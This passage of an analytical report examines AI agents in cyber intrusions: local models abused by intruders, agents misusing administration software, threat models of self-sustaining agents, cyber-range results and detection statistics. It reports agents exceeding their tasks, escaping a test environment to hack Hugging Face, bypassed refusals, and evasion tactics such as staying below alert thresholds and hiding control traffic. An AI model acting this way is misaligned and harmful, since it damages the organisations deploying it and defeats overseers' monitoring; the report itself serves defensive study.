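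Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory built a small demonstration. Their script described what its functions should do but did not contain the malicious code. A Google model on the same machine wrote the missing code, and the completed program deleted files from a dataset meant for training another model. The attacker still had to bring the script, so the attack did not rely entirely on software already on the machine. The model wrote the code but did not plan the attack.

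An intruder who depends on a local model has to use whichever one the victim installed, and it may refuse the intruder's requests. Oesch and colleagues therefore sort computers into four levels of exposure: those with no local model, those with a model that has strong safety training, those with one that has weak safety training, and those with an "uncensored" model, with its safeguards removed. They recommend treating a model's refusals as a security feature.

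That advice is sensible, but refusals are an unreliable barrier. Oesch and colleagues got past them in their own tests, and Claude did not refuse any of the work in Darktrace's test, although that work included finding the owner of a stolen password. The lowest level of exposure doesn't protect a target completely either, because an intruder can install a model. According to DCNews' *Hackerii folosesc sisteme autonome de inteligență artificială pentru atacuri în masă*, Google found that the espionage group UNC6508, which attacked several American hospitals, installed a model on compromised computers. This let the group avoid monitoring by commercial AI providers.

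By November 2026, a computer could have a local model that its owner hadn't chosen. In *Living off the Local Model*, Fleshman and Lucas (2026) tested Gemini Nano, a small model that Google supplies with its Chrome browser. They assumed the attacker already had an ordinary user's access to the computer. Half of the 500 test files held credentials, and the model found 93% of those. About a third of the files it flagged were false alarms, because the researchers had chosen harmless files that looked suspicious. When the harmless files were more ordinary, the share of false alarms fell to a tenth.

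The model was much weaker at planning. In a simulated operation, it had to read a password from a picture of a desk, unlock an archive, find the file containing a private key and set that file aside for theft. It succeeded in 60% of trials when given an open-ended order to recover credentials, and in 82% (41 of 50) when given a numbered plan and a running checklist. In two of the nine failures with the plan and checklist, it set aside the wrong file, and in the other seven it ran out of steps.

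Fleshman and Lucas conclude that the model plans poorly but reliably carries out a plan that a person supplies, though "reliably" overstates a success rate of 82%. The plan also told the model where to find the password and what the archive contained, so the improvement partly reflects information that an intruder would first need to discover. A model this limited is unlikely to recognise an unfamiliar management server, as Claude did in Monterrey, but it could still search a computer for an administrator's saved password without sending the files anywhere.

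The researchers expect these models to improve, since browser makers want them to be better at reading and acting on documents. Google declined to treat the findings as a flaw, arguing that an attacker running programs as the user can already do whatever the user can. Organisations that don't need the model can disable it.

### Whether assistants reach further than PowerShell

CrowdStrike argues that hijacked agents are more dangerous than intruders' earlier tools. In ITPro's *AI agents could make living off the land attacks ‘much more dangerous’*, Zeki Turedi, the company's field chief technology officer for Europe, said that PowerShell can reach only some of an organisation's technology, while an agent could theoretically reach all of it. His premise is that organisations give agents "the full privilege of the human user".

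But PowerShell also runs with the privileges of whoever starts it. A domain administrator can use it to manage computers across a Windows network. An assistant and a PowerShell window running under the same account on the same computer can open the same files and contact the same servers, unless one is further restricted. Assistants often run PowerShell themselves, as the backup agent did in Irregular's experiment.

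Turedi's argument is stronger for connected services. An intruder at a command prompt would need to find the employee's logins for Slack, GitHub and Jira and learn how to send requests to each. An assistant with connectors to these services can already use all of them in one task. This makes existing access easier to exploit, but only if someone has set up the connectors, and only within the assistant's permissions, which may let it read Jira but not change anything there.

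In Darktrace's test, the assistant opened the shared folders with an account whose password it had found on an unprotected server. A person could have found the password and opened the folders from a command line, but it would have taken more work.

It is uncertain how often organisations grant permissions as broad as Turedi assumes. Hendrik de Bruin of Check Point told IT-Online that agents "typically inherit the full privileges of the user who installs them", which supports Turedi's assumption for assistants on employees' own computers. However, one employee's privileges rarely extend to a whole organisation, and neither company gave a figure for how often such broad permissions are granted.

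The earlier cases are better evidence of what determines how far an attacker can reach. At Hugging Face, a credential with narrow permissions was enough to stop one capable agent. ConnectWise's credentials were broad enough to allow sign-ins to hundreds of tenants, and an ordinary script could have made those sign-ins.

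## How researchers model and test the capability of attacking agents

Many of the incidents described so far were discovered because an attacker left files exposed, so they are an uneven guide to what agents can do. Researchers also write threat models, which describe a possible attacker in advance, and test agents against targets built for the purpose. These tests have become much harder since 2025, and the best models have improved enough to keep up. But most tests record only whether an agent reached its goal, not whether it used a management console along the way.

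### Four threat models

A threat model specifies who the attacker is, what they want, what access and abilities they start with, which systems they target, and what harm the attack would cause. A hospital worried about a thief with one stolen password needs a different threat model and different tests from one worried about its own scheduling assistant.

In *Forewarned is Forearmed*, a survey of attacking agents, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) point out that many security applications of language models still assumed a human attacker. Once agents can act on their own, researchers need at least four models.

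| Threat model | Who sets the goal | Who picks the steps | Starting access | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person assisted by AI | The person | Mostly the person | Whatever the person has stolen or bought | The Gryxa toolkit |
| A person who delegates to an agent | The person | Mostly the agent | The same, handed to the agent | The Monterrey water utility |
| An agent that exceeds its task | A user or developer with another purpose | The agent | The permissions that came with the job | Irregular's wiki agents |
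| An agent that sustains itself | The agent, or an operator who has lost control of it | The agent | Whatever it can obtain and keep | None confirmed |

The expected harm also differs between the models. A person assisted by AI still has to do much of the work, which limits the number of victims. Delegating the work to an agent removes most of that limit, as the PaperCut attacker showed by breaking into 78 organisations in an hour. When an agent exceeds its task, the most likely victim is the organisation that deployed it, and the damage depends mainly on the agent's permissions. A self-sustaining agent would be harder to stop because arresting its operator or closing an account would not end the attack.

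Real cases can combine features of different models. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had orders to hack but went beyond their task. After incidents of this kind in summer 2026, Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that detecting such behaviour afterwards would not be enough and called for real-time oversight.

### The IAPS model of a self-sustaining agent

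In March 2026, the policy institute IAPS published *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, in which Ee, Rosen and colleagues model such an agent in detail. They define it as an AI system that can plan and carry out attacks on well-defended networks for weeks or months without continuous human oversight. The agent must at least match a criminal group that can put ten experienced hackers and up to $1 million into one operation over several months.

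The definition requires two sets of abilities. Offensive abilities are those needed to break into a network, move through it and stay hidden. Operational abilities keep the agent itself running, and Ee and colleagues divide them into five tactics:

- setting up and maintaining the computers and software the agent runs on
- coordinating its copies and passing orders between them
- obtaining computing power and money
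- avoiding detection and shutdown
- adapting to defences and improving its own abilities

An agent without an operator needs all five, but one working for a person can leave some of this to its operator, for instance by running on machines the operator rents. Ee and colleagues suggest three ways an operator could lose control: the agent's goals could diverge from the operator's, an adversary could hijack the agent, or several agents could interact in ways nobody predicted.

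None of the five tactics specifically concerns administration software on a target. Ee and colleagues expect agents to use existing networks, hiding their messages in web traffic and on legitimate cloud platforms. They also argue that an agent would be conspicuous inside a victim's network, because the files of a large open model take up roughly 150 to 800 gigabytes, about 100,000 times as much as a large piece of conventional malware. They therefore distinguish the agents that give orders from the smaller programs that may carry them out on a victim's machines. Administration software makes the model's size less of an obstacle, because an agent with access to a management server can stay outside the network and use client programs the victim has already installed.

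#### The forecast

The forecast uses a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in a human expert's working time, that the model can complete with a given probability, here 50%. Ee and colleagues set the threshold at a month of work, or about 192 hours. On software tasks, GPT-5.2 had reached 6 hours and 34 minutes by December 2025. If horizons doubled every seven months, models would reach a month in late 2028. On hacking tasks, the best models were at 1 hour and 20 minutes in about mid-2025, and they would reach a month in spring 2030 if horizons doubled every eight months. Ee and colleagues call these dates a rough sketch. A 50% success rate may be too low for steps that an attacker can try only once but more than enough for steps that are easy to repeat.

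Both doubling times now look too long. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in May 2026, gives a doubling time of 4.7 months for hacking tasks since late 2024 and, based on METR's data, 4.2 months for software tasks. With these doubling times, the IAPS calculation gives dates of about spring 2028 and late summer 2027. These dates are approximate because AISI calculated its doubling times for an 80% success rate. They may also be too late, because AISI found that two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were well above the trend.

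Events since March have matched parts of the model. Ee and colleagues include a fictional scenario set in 2029, in which an agent escapes from its test environment and gets into a classified network. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 began with a similar escape, and the agents coordinated their work and maintained their own control channels, but they depended on OpenAI's computers throughout. The ARTEX agents that stole access to AI services used a simple form of the tactic of obtaining resources, although people had evidently set them to do it. No public case combines all five tactics.

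#### The policy proposals

Ee and colleagues make seven recommendations. They want governments to track these agents' progress, standardize reporting of incidents involving autonomous systems, fund defensive research and help protect essential services such as utilities and hospitals. They also propose tighter control over access to models, computing power and finance, including identity checks on customers. For governments' own use of such agents, they recommend research into keeping the agents under control and legal limits that include senior approval for high-risk operations.

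Identity checks would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, since the agents belonged to the company that developed them. The research on control is more relevant because it covers monitoring an agent for signs of failure and shutting it down safely. However, the recommendation is aimed mainly at defence and intelligence agencies, whereas the July attack began at a commercial developer.

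### Isolated puzzles and exploit benchmarks

The simplest tests are capture-the-flag puzzles, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a small system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. They are cheap to run and easy to score. AISI's suite has 95 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The tasks cover skills such as taking programs apart, attacking websites and breaking encryption. No model could complete the expert level before April 2025. A year later, AISI reported that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

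AISI calculates time horizons from its narrow tasks, which are becoming too easy to show differences between the best models. The longest task takes an expert about 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, partly because success rates without the limit are too high to calculate a time horizon.

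RAND, an American research organisation, used puzzles to compare people who had chatbots with agents working almost alone. In its earlier study, people had up to eight hours to solve the puzzles with the help of chatbots from August 2025. The chatbots made no statistically significant difference, and almost nobody solved the harder puzzles. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, running on Sonnet and Opus 4.6, on the same puzzles. The agent solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Its instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person intervened only when a process got stuck.

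Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now solve such puzzles. That is probably right, but the researchers ran the agents themselves, using the kind of instructions a novice might write, rather than testing novices with agents. The newer test also changed both the model and how it was used, so it can't show how much each contributed to the improvement.

One agent also used progress that a different model had left on a target, which saved it time and money. This makes the results a slightly less clean measure of skill, but this kind of reuse is realistic. In July, OpenAI's agents used signing material that earlier agents had left on a server. An intruder's agent could similarly benefit from an unauthorised remote tool left from an earlier break-in.

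Exploit benchmarks test one difficult skill: turning a known weakness into a working attack. *ExploitGym* (2026), the benchmark from the Hugging Face incident, takes its tasks from real vulnerabilities in ordinary programs, the engine that runs code in Google's Chrome browser, and the core of the Linux operating system. Researchers can switch common defences on or off to see how much each one hinders a model.

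OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. An estimated 30 to 40% of the tasks have no valid solution, so if the score covers the full set, the model solved roughly 60 to 70% of the solvable tasks. The score also depends on whether OpenAI had added a check that was missing in July, which confirms that a model used the intended weakness.

On another benchmark, ExploitBench, Astra scored 100% on the public version but 39.0% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months, according to noze. The model may have learned about the older vulnerabilities in training, which would raise its score on the public version. The newer tasks may also be harder. In either case, the perfect score is weak evidence of how the model would perform against a newly disclosed flaw.

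Irregular also tests models on real software and hardware with no known flaw to start from. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra had success rates of 63% on easy challenges, 30% on medium and 39% on hard, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the most difficult challenges. Both did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so challenges that people consider harder aren't always harder for models.

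None of these tests involves much administration software. An agent can be excellent at exploiting a browser and still fail to recognise a management server. It can also do serious damage with little skill at writing exploits, as the ConnectWise attackers did with valid credentials.

### Cyber ranges

A cyber range is a simulated network built for practising or measuring attacks and defence. An agent in a range has to explore, find credentials, move between machines and decide what to do next, so the test is closer to a real intrusion than a puzzle is. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025), a talk on the institute's early designs, gives reasons for building ranges, including that puzzles lack realism and complexity and represent defenders' monitoring poorly.

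AISI's first two ranges were The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small company network, and Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. The agent starts with access to the network, and the designers have arranged the weaknesses in a sequence. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. A newer version later completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

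The designers of such a range decide in advance which machines lead to the goal. An agent may therefore go through a management server only because the designers placed one on the route.

#### Zero Energy

AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, has no planned attack route. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and that the NCSC helped review its security. The company's office, management and research systems each have a separate Active Directory. Administrators do privileged work on a dedicated workstation, and security software runs on the machines. The agent starts without a login for any of the Windows networks and must obtain the scrambled password of the research network's built-in administrator account.

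AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra completed 11, and an unrelated technical fault ended another, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took five hours, which some headlines reported as the time it needed to solve the range.

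The result surprised AISI, which had spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The models formed hypotheses about the network's defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

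An error in the network's setup made part of AISI's test easier than intended by letting the models reach protected internal servers without first breaking into the outward-facing ones. The models still had no login, so the runs are good evidence of what they can do from inside a network, but weaker evidence that they can get in. Mathur reports that the next version will separately test attacks that start inside and outside the network.

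In other ways, the test may understate what the models can do. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* quotes AISI calling the results "a floor, not a ceiling". Better scaffolding, a larger budget or a person guiding the agent could improve the results.

AISI had turned off the models' safeguards against hacking, so a criminal would find the public versions harder to use for attacks. That obstacle may not last, because users can remove the safeguards from models with freely downloadable weights. Help Net Security quotes Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, as saying that such models are 4 to 6 months behind the best ones. Haigh expects them to have comparable hacking abilities during 2027.

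### What the ranges leave out

Zero Energy's security software could block an action automatically, but there was no security team to investigate an alert, isolate a machine or change a password. AISI had said that its earlier ranges lacked active defenders, defensive tools and penalties for setting off alerts, and Zero Energy added defensive tools. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Haigh warned that the Zero Energy results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

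An agent that is not penalised for being noticed has no reason to avoid noisy methods. It loses only time by trying thousands of passwords or scanning every machine. In a real network, the same behaviour may end the attack, as when account lockouts defeated Storm-0940's password guessing. A range could deduct points for each alert, but its designers would have to choose the size of the deduction, and companies vary widely in whether anyone reads their alerts.

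The administration software is also unlike what many organisations use. Zero Energy ran entirely on the company's own machines, with no cloud identity provider, which AISI acknowledges is unusual today. The range therefore can't test an attack through cloud identities, like the one on ConnectWise's customers.

The range has no ordinary users, which could make the test easier because nobody can report a strange login or a slow computer. It could also make the test harder, since there is no one to approve a malicious request, reuse a password or leave an access token in a public dataset. Zero Energy also lacked the old, half-forgotten systems that real networks accumulate. Haigh said it may be more secure than many companies' networks, and thought it possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British companies on their own.

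The attack on Hugging Face is a reason to take that seriously. Some of the agents in that attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every attempt at Zero Energy. They were a small minority and worked alongside a stronger research model, so the comparison is loose. Still, a model that can't defeat a hardened range can contribute to a real break-in when someone has left a working credential where agents can get it.

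### A range in which agents took over a management tool

One published experiment included active defenders and also produced the most direct evidence of agents using administration software without being specifically told to. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) tested whether investigators could still identify a hacking group by its methods if AI agents did the hacking. They had Claude Opus 4.6 imitate five well-known groups in two cyber ranges, based on each group's entry in ATT&CK. An AI defender had 30 minutes to secure the network before each attack began, and the two sides then competed for about five and a half hours.

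The enterprise range had about 20 machines and a working copy of Velociraptor, which security teams use to examine and control many computers from one place. In eight of the ten runs, the attacker logged in to Velociraptor and used it for command and control, though one passage in the paper says that all the attackers did this. This gave the attacker the highest privileges on the machines Velociraptor managed. In one run, the attacker took over the whole Windows domain in 84 minutes without the defender noticing.

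None of the five groups' profiles included this technique, so the agents did not get the idea from them. If the rest of the instructions did not mention the tool either, the case meets the second condition for unplanned use, that nobody told the agent to look for the tool. It does not meet the strongest condition, because the agents had orders to attack.

However, the range made the tool easy to take over. Its designers had left working preset credentials for the network equipment and monitoring software, much as Irregular had left a password in its backup agent's folder. Balassone and colleagues report that the attackers used these credentials whenever the defender failed to change them. All ten runs also used the same attacking model and scaffolding, so they don't show that other agents would behave the same way.

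The agents in the range could easily get a login for a management console, and most of them used it. This supports the view that attackers such as the dental-clinic criminal build their own control channels partly because they lack such access.

The defenders did badly in the enterprise range. Balassone and colleagues count all ten runs there as successful attacks, although in one the attacker took only two firewalls, which does not meet their own definition of success. The smaller defending model lost an average of 9.8 machines per run, compared with 4.6 for Opus. Early detection did not necessarily help. The fastest detection, after eight minutes, came in a run where the attacker eventually controlled all 12 target machines.

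The other range represented two organisations, a healthcare provider and a government agency, with stricter separation between parts of the network. The attackers succeeded on only two machines, and only after the defender's session had ended. Balassone and colleagues conclude that the layout of the network decided the outcome. That is plausible, but the ranges also differed in which credentials were available, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of layout.

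No published range appears to have been designed to measure whether agents use management tools unprompted. A better test would give agents a goal that does not mention such tools and run them in networks that are identical except that only some have a management server. It would also vary how hard the server's credentials are to find, and record how often agents noticed the server, tried to log in and used it once inside. Zero Energy comes close in one respect because nobody planned a route through it, but an agent succeeds there by obtaining one administrator's scrambled password, whichever systems it uses to get it.

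### From test results to risk thresholds

AI developers use evidence like this to decide what safeguards a model needs. Their policies set capability thresholds, and a model that reaches one needs stronger safeguards before the company releases it or, in some cases, continues developing it.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two cyber thresholds. A model is rated High if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets. It is rated Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, important systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. The range results are most relevant to that last ability, because the models in Zero Energy were given a goal but no route to it.

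Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical threshold. It had found exploitable, previously unknown flaws in browsers and operating systems on its own. OpenAI released the model with stronger safeguards, and it refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers risky. In tests that tried to trick it into helping with forbidden hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, an attacker whose request is refused can often try again.

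Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches the cyber threshold if it could help attackers with high-impact attacks so much that the expected extra damage would be severe. Google DeepMind also sets a lower alert level so that it can respond before a model reaches the threshold. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had no formal cyber threshold in May 2025. It listed cyber operations as an ability to investigate and monitor, and set fixed thresholds only for other dangers, such as chemical and biological weapons. Developers revise these policies often, so the 2025 wording may no longer apply.

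All of these definitions mainly concern what a model enables an attacker to do. They fit a person who uses or directs an AI better than an agent that exceeds its task, because such an agent may need very little hacking skill. Irregular's backup agent needed only a password from a nearby file, which a model far below any of these thresholds could have used. OpenAI addresses this risk partly by monitoring Astra's full working records, including its written reasoning, and by requiring the model to pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use it. Even so, Gooding reports that independent testers found Astra going beyond the scope of its tasks.

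## Detecting and limiting the misuse of administration software

AISI's ranges had no security team to notice and stop an agent. Most large organisations have one, but when an intruder uses administration software, the team has to spot malicious use of a program that the organisation has already approved.

### What approval leaves out

An organisation approves a program after checking who made it and what it does, but those checks don't cover who later uses it. A remote-support client runs the same code for a technician as for a thief with the technician's password. According to CISA, a common misconception is that a legitimate administrative tool is safe to allow everywhere. In authorised attacks, CISA's staff often found overly broad exceptions for PsExec, a Microsoft utility that runs programs on other computers. These exceptions existed because administrators used PsExec in their daily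 work. Administrators also ask for exceptions when they worry that security software will block their tools.

Approved destinations have the same weakness. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) describes a test in which Mandiant's staff tricked a company's internal AI assistant, which managed source code, into copying sensitive code to a GitHub account they controlled. The assistant had permission to read the code, and the company had approved GitHub as a destination, so neither check stopped the copying.

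A familiar name can also make an attacker's access token look legitimate. Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* reports that suspected North Korean intruders at cryptocurrency companies named their GitHub access tokens after Microsoft Copilot. Someone skimming a list of tokens could mistake them for part of an AI assistant that the company had installed.

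### Comparing a session with normal administration

Defenders compare each session (one sign-in and everything done under it) with a baseline, a record of how the organisation's administrators and automated jobs usually behave. They look at the account, the time, the origin of the connection, and the sequence and speed of the actions.

The time of a job, the number of machines it reaches and the account that ordered it mean little on their own. Suppose a management server starts a job on 300 laptops at two in the morning. If the patching account does this every month, there is little to investigate, but if the order came from a help-desk account that normally opens one laptop at a time, somebody should investigate it immediately.

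The ConnectWise sign-ins stood out because they came from a commercial hosting company instead of Microsoft's cloud. Malicious traffic doesn't always come from a suspicious source, though. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes an attacker who harvested thousands of other parties' credentials in less than six hours. The attacker ran a group of agents from one victim's cloud systems, so the traffic came from a legitimate company's addresses. CISA also warns against trusting a cloud provider's whole address range, since anyone can rent a machine there.

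Activity too fast for a person typing is automated, but it may be a software update rather than an attack. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* reports that CISA, in an alert of 30 November 2026, advised organisations to watch for unusual bursts of activity together with disabled security tools and abnormal outbound traffic. Patching systems routinely produce bursts of activity, but a burst is much less routine when it follows the shutdown of a server's antivirus.

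The sequence of actions is often the most informative part, because an intruder has to take certain steps to make progress. An administrator may have good reasons to read a stored password, sign in to a second server or create an account. It is rarer for a single session to include all three within a minute, on servers the account has never used.

Establishing a baseline of normal activity requires cooperation that many organisations lack. CISA found that security staff often work apart from the IT department, so they don't learn what normal administration looks like. It also found that investigating odd behaviour in a large organisation can take several months. Good processes can make a large difference. *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices* (Bennet, 2026) describes two authorised attacks on critical infrastructure organisations. At one, CISA's team gained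 privileges across the Windows domain, and the security staff never flagged it. The other organisation caught and isolated the initial attempt. Two organisations are too few to say which outcome is typical.

Logs also have to remain intact and available after an intrusion. CISA recommends copying them to a separate system where nobody can alter them. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents*, an executive of the security company Mitiga argues that when the suspect is an AI agent, defenders should rely on logs from the systems it acted on and treat the agent's own account as an unverified claim. The same article reports that OpenAI notified Australia of a breach by one of its agents 84 days after it happened. By then, a victim that deletes its logs after 30 days would no longer have those from the breach.

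### Why rare attacks produce so many false alarms

A very accurate detector can be nearly useless when attacks are rare. If a company records 10,000 administration sessions and one is malicious, a detector that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of normal sessions would raise about 100 false alarms and at most one correct one.

The detector will almost certainly flag the malicious session, but it will also flag 1% of the 9,999 normal ones, or about 100. Any given alarm therefore has about a 1% chance of being real. The 99% figure is the share of attacks that the detector flags. An analyst looking at an alarm needs to know what share of alarms are attacks, which depends mostly on how rare attacks are.

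Checking all 101 alarms at 30 minutes each would take about 50 hours. Elastic reports that its own security team used AI agents to cut the time to assess an alert from 30 minutes to under three. At three minutes each, the alarms would take about five hours. But an analyst or AI model that has just dismissed 60 harmless alarms may well dismiss the real one too.

Suppose the company has other signals that are just as accurate, and that all the signals are independent, meaning that a normal session that sets off one is no more likely than other normal sessions to set off another. If the company raises an alarm only when all of them fire, false alarms fall quickly with each added signal.

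| Signals that must all fire | Share of attacks caught | False alarms per 10,000 sessions | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 99% | About 100 | About 1% |
| Two | 98% | About 1 | About 50% |
| Three | 97% | About 0.01 | About 99% |

Before any signal fires, the odds that a session is malicious are 1 to 9,999. Each signal is 99 times as likely to fire on an attack as on a normal session, so each one that fires multiplies the odds by 99. The odds rise to about 1 to 101 after one signal, nearly even after two, and about 97 to 1 after three.

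Real signals are weaker and rarely independent. A technician who repairs a failed server from home at night logs in at an odd time, from an odd place, and runs an unusual burst of commands, all for the same innocent reason. If the second signal flags half of the normal sessions that the first has flagged, instead of 1% of them, the company still has about 50 false alarms for each true one. A second measure of speed adds very little to a detector that already has one. Evidence from a different source, such as whether the IT department has a record of ordering the work, is more useful.

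If a defender investigates only sessions that trigger every signal, more attacks go undetected as each signal becomes less sensitive. For example, requiring four independent signals that each catch 80% of attacks and flag 5% of normal sessions would almost eliminate false alarms but miss 59% of attacks. A defender can instead give each signal a score and investigate sessions with a high total.

Decoys produce few false alarms. Britain's NCSC recommends placing false credentials or other tripwires where no legitimate user would go, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. A normal session should almost never touch one, so even a single alarm is worth investigating, although a vulnerability scanner or a curious employee may occasionally set one off.

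### Whether agents are harder to detect

Google's threat researchers reported on 16 November 2026 that criminals and suspected Chinese espionage groups were using ARTEX and similar frameworks in live intrusions. According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), the researchers found that the frameworks currently "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces in code and network traffic that make them easier to catch. They expect attacks to become stealthier as the frameworks and their underlying models improve. TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* reports that Google expects espionage groups that depend on staying hidden to use these noisy tools selectively for now.

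Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a report for IAPS, are more pessimistic and think a significant "detection gap" is likely, with agents harder to detect than conventional attackers. Human intruders have habits that defenders can learn, whereas an agent could write new code and vary its steps in every intrusion. It could also keep each action below the level that triggers an alarm, and use the same tools as the AI agents that IT departments run legitimately. An attacker can also divide the work among several AI providers, so that each sees only harmless-looking fragments.

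PROMPTFLUX, malware that Google documented in 2025, contained instructions for a model to rewrite the malware's source code every hour. This is a good reason to expect lists of known malicious files to go out of date faster. It is weaker evidence against behavioural detection, because the rewritten program still has to do something on the victim's computer.

Elastic starts from a real attack. It goes through the Hugging Face intrusion stage by stage and matches the published details to detection rules that its customers can already switch on. It recommends watching for four outcomes:

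- a data-processing program or web service starts a command line or a download tool
- something collects passwords or keys
- someone uses those credentials in an unusual way
- a new program or an AI tool contacts an unusual destination.

Elastic advises customers to keep these rules on even when an approved AI agent triggers them. It doesn't claim complete coverage, and it excludes agents built to evade its rules. Matching rules to an attack afterwards doesn't show whether they would have fired in time or how many normal sessions they would have flagged. Hugging Face's own tools raised warnings that nobody connected soon enough, so more warnings might not have helped.

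The Hugging Face agents also left unusual traces. They repeated actions that had already succeeded, followed skilled steps with malformed commands, and searched for the name of the benchmark they were trying to beat. Elastic suggests using such traces as context for an investigation, not as grounds for blocking a session. Because these signs mostly come from agents' mistakes, better models will probably leave fewer.

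Much of the apparent disagreement arises because the sources cover different periods. Google describes the tools of autumn 2026, Elastic describes one attack in July, and Mittelsteadt and colleagues are mainly concerned with future developments. Google and IAPS expect the same trend. IAPS and Elastic do disagree about how much an agent can change an attack and still succeed. IAPS expects variation between attacks to weaken behavioural baselines as well as file signatures. Elastic's approach depends on intruders still having to get credentials, use them and contact the outside world, whatever route they take.

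CISA's November alert supports Elastic on this point. According to the alert, as quoted by MeriTalk, the frameworks "do not change the tactics, techniques, and procedures" that attackers use, only their speed and scale. But watching for outcomes works only if the outcome is unusual. A web server that starts a command line is suspicious almost anywhere, but reading every mailbox at night is normal for a backup service, and an intruder with the service's credential could do the same. The IAPS report's pessimism is therefore more convincing for administration software than for intrusions in general.

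Google's finding that agents are noisy may also reflect the bias towards careless attackers in many of the published cases. Google's November report describes a system that turned newly released patches into working attacks without a person involved. That system was discovered because its operator had left a server exposed.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues still consider detection worth the effort, citing a model in which modest improvements sharply reduce attackers' success. They reason that each barrier forces an agent to try again, and each attempt is another chance to catch it. As a hypothetical example, an agent that needs 20 risky steps has a 36% chance of finishing unnoticed if each step carries an independent 5% risk of detection. If that risk rises to 10%, the chance falls to 12%. The benefit disappears if the defender takes longer to respond than the agent takes to finish.

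Proposed measures include AI systems for sorting alerts, decoys designed for agents, verifiable identifiers for legitimate agents, a common format for alerts, and an exchange where AI and cloud companies would combine what each can see. The identifiers would help only if most legitimate agents carried them. Otherwise, an agent without one would not stand out. Decoys may work well while agents remain hasty. Ireland's cybersecurity agency expects current agent frameworks to interact with decoys, but Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) reports that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has warned that decoys will have to change as the frameworks do.

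### Preventive measures and the steps they interrupt

Restricting an account's permissions limits what an intruder who steals it can do, even if the intruder goes undetected. CISA's November alert recommends giving each account only the privileges it needs, limiting what an organisation exposes to the internet, patching promptly, using phishing-resistant login factors, and dividing networks into separate parts. It adds that none of these measures is enough on its own. Applied to administration software, they interrupt an intrusion at several points.

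If a company allows only listed programs to run, an intruder can't start an unlisted monitoring client like the one downloaded in the Komari case. The list should also specify who may use each tool and on which machines, because an intruder can otherwise bring in a product that the company uses elsewhere. These restrictions don't stop an intruder who takes over the approved console.

AI agents belong in the inventory too. In guidance published with its partners in May 2026, CISA advises organisations not to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. According to Kovalsky's *The First Federal Guidance on AI Agents Is Here*, the guidance also tells organisations to establish exactly what an agent can reach before they grant it access, and to check again as that changes. Kovalsky, who works for the security vendor Netskope, points out that an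 agent's access tends to grow as staff connect it to more tools to solve immediate problems.

Separate administrator accounts can stop an attacker who has infected one computer from taking control of others. An administrator reads email and browses the web with an ordinary account and uses a second account only for administration, preferably on a dedicated computer. Malware that arrives by email can then steal only the ordinary account's passwords. A phishing-resistant login factor adds protection to the second account, but it can't make up for a flaw in the software that checks it. In May 2026, Google disclosed that a criminal had used AI to develop an exploit that could bypass two-factor login in a popular open-source administration tool, Help Net Security reports.

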